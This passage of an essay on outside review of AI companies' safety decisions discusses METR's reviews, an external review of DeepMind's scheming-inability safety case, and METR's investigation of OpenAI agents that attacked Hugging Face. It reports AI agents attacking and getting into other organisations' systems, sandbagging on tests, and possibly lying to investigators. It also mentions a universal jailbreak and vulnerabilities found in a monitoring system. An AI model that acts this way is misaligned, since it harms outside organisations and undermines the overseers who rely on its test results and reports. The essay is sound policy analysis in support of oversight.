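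Shared beliefs are harder to deal with, because nobody experiences them as pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its best model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Those 16 people knew the model well, but they worked together and had probably heard one another's opinions of it, so answering privately would not have made their judgments independent. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk.

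Staff at these companies may share an even more basic belief, that the world is safer if their company builds the most advanced models than if others do. People who reject this belief are less likely to apply and more likely to leave. Internal critics can therefore be very good at judging whether a model is ready but still rarely ask whether the company should be training it.

A critic's dependence on the people she criticises is easier to reduce. In the illustration, the tester may have to return to a team whose budget the executive controls. Any change to her pay or position for the next year could require approval from the board's safety committee, and the moderator could report to the directors, as an internal auditor would. The directors would still need to know whether the tester was right. At Anthropic, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, so it doesn't have to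 rely only on a critic's managers to learn whether she is right.

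## Outside review of AI companies' decisions

Directors who want to know whether an internal critic is right can ask an outsider. AI companies already give access to a fair number of outsiders, but most test models, and few examine the company's reasons for releasing them.

### Testing a model and reviewing a decision

When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards in general rather than for one request. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, and that its outside testers confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

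The institute did a tester's job by finding a fault in the model. A reviewer of the release would have started by examining OpenAI's conclusion that the fault no longer mattered. OpenAI had organised the tests behind that conclusion and stood to gain from launching on time, and the people who found the jailbreak couldn't check the repair. The repair may have worked perfectly, but a director would still want to know all this before approving the launch, and she couldn't learn it from a longer list of jailbreaks.

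OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Whether those claims justify a release is a separate question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "confirmatory assessments" that come closer to addressing it by checking how a developer did its own assessment and whether its conclusions are well supported. These still take the developer's framework as given, so if a company sets its danger threshold too high, an assessor can truthfully report that a dangerous model is below it.

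The company also makes choices before testing starts. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, ask who sets the targets, why the testers were chosen and who decides what counts as a successful attack. A model can appear free of a fault only because nobody told the testers to look for it.

Outside reviewers can also examine a company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Nobody could have found these problems by attacking the model. METR then reviewed the argument again, taking into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. But the review came out in May and didn't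 cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

### A review of a DeepMind safety case

The most detailed public example of decision review did not require inside access to the company. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined it using methods from older safety-critical industries.

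DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running, to cause severe harm in secret. It then uses tests to argue that the model lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm in secret.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. Each read it alone and listed concerns before the group discussed them. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, checked every step of the argument, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

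The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions or had written it as research, and they found no definition of "severe harm". The case covers "internal deployment" but doesn't specify whether that means a few DeepMind teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't specify which tools the model would have or how long the conclusion would remain valid, even though DeepMind would presumably keep making its models more capable.

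The reviewers' most important objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. This was an accident, as DeepMind could reply, but a deliberate fault might get past ordinary checks in the same way, without much stealth. The reviewers' other example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a software error in 2012, less than half of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

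Better tests would not have fixed this part of the argument. Suppose DeepMind is 95% sure that the model lacks stealth, but only 70% sure that severe harm requires stealth. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is about 67%. Testing until it is 99% sure about the first would raise that chance only to about 69%, while becoming 90% sure about the second would raise it to about 86%.

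The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack stealth in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They found these gaps with about four person-months of work and mostly public documents, so other companies have little reason to think such a review is impractical.

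They recommend that developers name the decision a safety case supports, define the harm, describe the system and who will use it, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. If some evidence has to stay secret, developers should disclose that it exists, explain what it contributes and show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, or they may pick up the developer's blind spots.

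### What counts as answering a doubt

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a doubt that could defeat an argument. Barrett and colleagues attached each defeater to the step of the argument it threatened, so readers could see which conclusions depended on an unanswered doubt. The table lists three of their defeaters, and the answers are illustrative.

| Defeater | What could answer it | What would not |
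|---|---|---|
| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | Evidence that ordinary checks would stop a clumsy but harmful change | A worse score for the model on the stealth tests |
| The model may have done badly on purpose | Tests that can detect hidden ability | More tests of the same kind |
| Nobody knows who will use the model | A list of teams and tools, with the claim limited to them | A promise that use will stay internal |

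A developer can show that a doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate the remaining risk, tell the decision-makers about it, and get them to accept it openly. To its credit, DeepMind had listed several of these doubts, called defeaters, itself, but it said only that the case would hold in the near future despite them. Barrett and colleagues didn't count this as an answer, since DeepMind neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

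This is a stricter version of the written replies that George Ball never got. But a developer that can mark its own defeaters as answered will be tempted to do so too early. The person who raised a defeater should at least be able to record that the answer didn't satisfy her.

### The investigations at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

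OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates they could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to what they did. This was a reasonable question, although the answer could shift some of the blame away from OpenAI. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how good its investigation and repairs were.

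The investigation told the public a lot about OpenAI's agents but very little about the people running them. The decision to restart evaluations, which the investigation excluded, deserved its own review. OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations in early July because its agents had caused a security problem. It approved a restart on 7 July, according to Redwood Research's version of the findings, and the attack began four days later. Reviewers would ask who approved the restart, on what evidence, and whether anybody objected.

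The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and said in a draft that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with roughly 1,300. They also checked for missing records by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. More reviewers should check for missing records, because a company that selects the evidence can mislead an honest reviewer even if it doesn't edit the report.

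The investigators still had less access than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Because there was so much to read, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warned that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

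OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a basic description of its terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether the cuts hid anything important to their conclusions. They said the cuts did not, except where noted. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

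METR admitted in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some judgement calls in drafting. It stood by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but every reviewer who hopes to be invited back feels the same pressure, and most won't disclose it.

OpenAI drew on the findings for its own report on the attack. METR and Redwood staff later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. This work is useful, but it is another test rather than a review of the company's decisions.

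In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three had been closely involved with the METR investigation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but reviewers who rely on conversations with staff will learn less if the staff think such conversations are dangerous.

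### Promises and laws by December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, a voluntary White House accord encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could follow the accord by hiring someone to test its models, without ever letting anyone examine a decision. The accord also left open how to pay these outsiders and what access to give them.

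Anthropic has done the most so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six METR staff computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. This is much better than what OpenAI offered in August.

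According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Two of its other partners don't yet meet that standard. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Faculty, which is part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

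METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, but its list of publications included no report on them as of 23 November.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

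These are serious projects by capable groups, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. As thezvi points out, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk only to some of its staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The most promising part is a second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

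State laws may eventually make some outside review compulsory. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The main advantage of a legal duty is that a company can't end the arrangement after a bad report. The usefulness of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors must examine a company's framework or only check that the company followed it.

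### Five points of design

| Review | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Right to publish | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case | The reviewers themselves | No DeepMind payment reported | Mostly public documents | Free | None |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | OpenAI | METR, with free model access | Selected records, some staff | OpenAI could cut anything non-public | None |
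| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, which takes no fees for such work | Close to an employee's | No veto, narrow cuts | None announced |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited | More limited | None announced |
| OpenAI's November projects | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Set project by project | OpenAI can request cuts | None announced |

In every case where reviewers had inside access, the company chose them. This can undermine a review even if all the candidates are honest. Suppose five qualified reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a bad safety case. If one is picked at random, the case has a 30% chance of passing. If the company correctly guesses their views and picks the most favourable, the chance is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), because the case passes if at least one of the five would accept it.

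A regulator could draw reviewers from a list of qualified people. Until one does, a company's directors could choose them without consulting the executives. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review for the August risk report.

Money is easier to deal with, at least for now. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse fees. Smaller groups may not be able to. Donations probably won't cover all the reviews if many more companies need them. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund that someone else distributes.

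Companies have good reason to worry that secrets they share with outside reviewers could be stolen. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having reviewers work on the company's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk without withholding evidence from them.

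None of the published arrangements gives reviewers the power to delay anything, a power that NASA's independent engineers have. Giving an outsider a veto might be a mistake, because a reviewer who loses nothing from a delay has little reason to approve a useful product. A company could instead commit its board to read the review before approving a major release, and to publish its reasons if it approves the release against the reviewers' advice.

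This would work only if reviews became faster. METR's reviews of the August risk report were finished in late October and November. The DeepMind review took three months, but its six members worked one day a week, about 78 working days in total. They would have needed about 13 days working full time, if the steps could be done that quickly. Starting before the model is finished would save more time, since reviewers can question a premise or a threshold before the last test results come in.

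### Friendly reviewers and hostile ones

A sceptic could say that the people qualified to review these companies think much as the companies do. The field is certainly small, so a company looking for outside reviewers will keep finding the same people. For example, DeepMind's safety case cites an essay by Ajeya Cotra as part of the expert consensus for one of its premises, and Cotra was also one of the METR staff who investigated OpenAI. This overlap is no criticism of her.

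METR shares assumptions with Anthropic but has still rejected its reasoning about automated research. Shared assumptions are more likely to limit which questions reviewers ask, as they do for the companies' internal critics. Including people from other fields widens the range of questions somewhat. Barrett's team included experts in system safety and raised many objections that an aviation or nuclear engineer would, such as the lack of a description of where the model would operate. But aviation engineers also tend to assume that the aeroplane they are assessing should fly, and reviewers with a similar outlook may not ask whether the company should be training the model at all. A panel needs at least one member who doubts the whole project to raise that question.

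Adding such people invites the opposite complaint, that they will repeat the fault of Team B, whose organisers chose members with a gloomy view of the Soviet Union. Barrett and colleagues did set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they developed only the three counter-cases that seemed most promising, so the fact that they found serious objections is weak evidence about the model. The objections are much stronger evidence because anybody can check them, for example by looking at whether DeepMind defined severe harm. Barrett and colleagues also went through every step of the argument, so they had less freedom than Team B to pick subjects that suited them.

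Hostile reviewers are useful for finding defeaters, which are reasons a safety case might be wrong, but they shouldn't decide whether the case holds. The company should have to answer each defeater, and directors with their own technical adviser should judge the answers. A company might reasonably refuse to show its secrets to a declared opponent, but it could still give that person the public version of the safety case and ask the reviewers with full access to follow up the objections.
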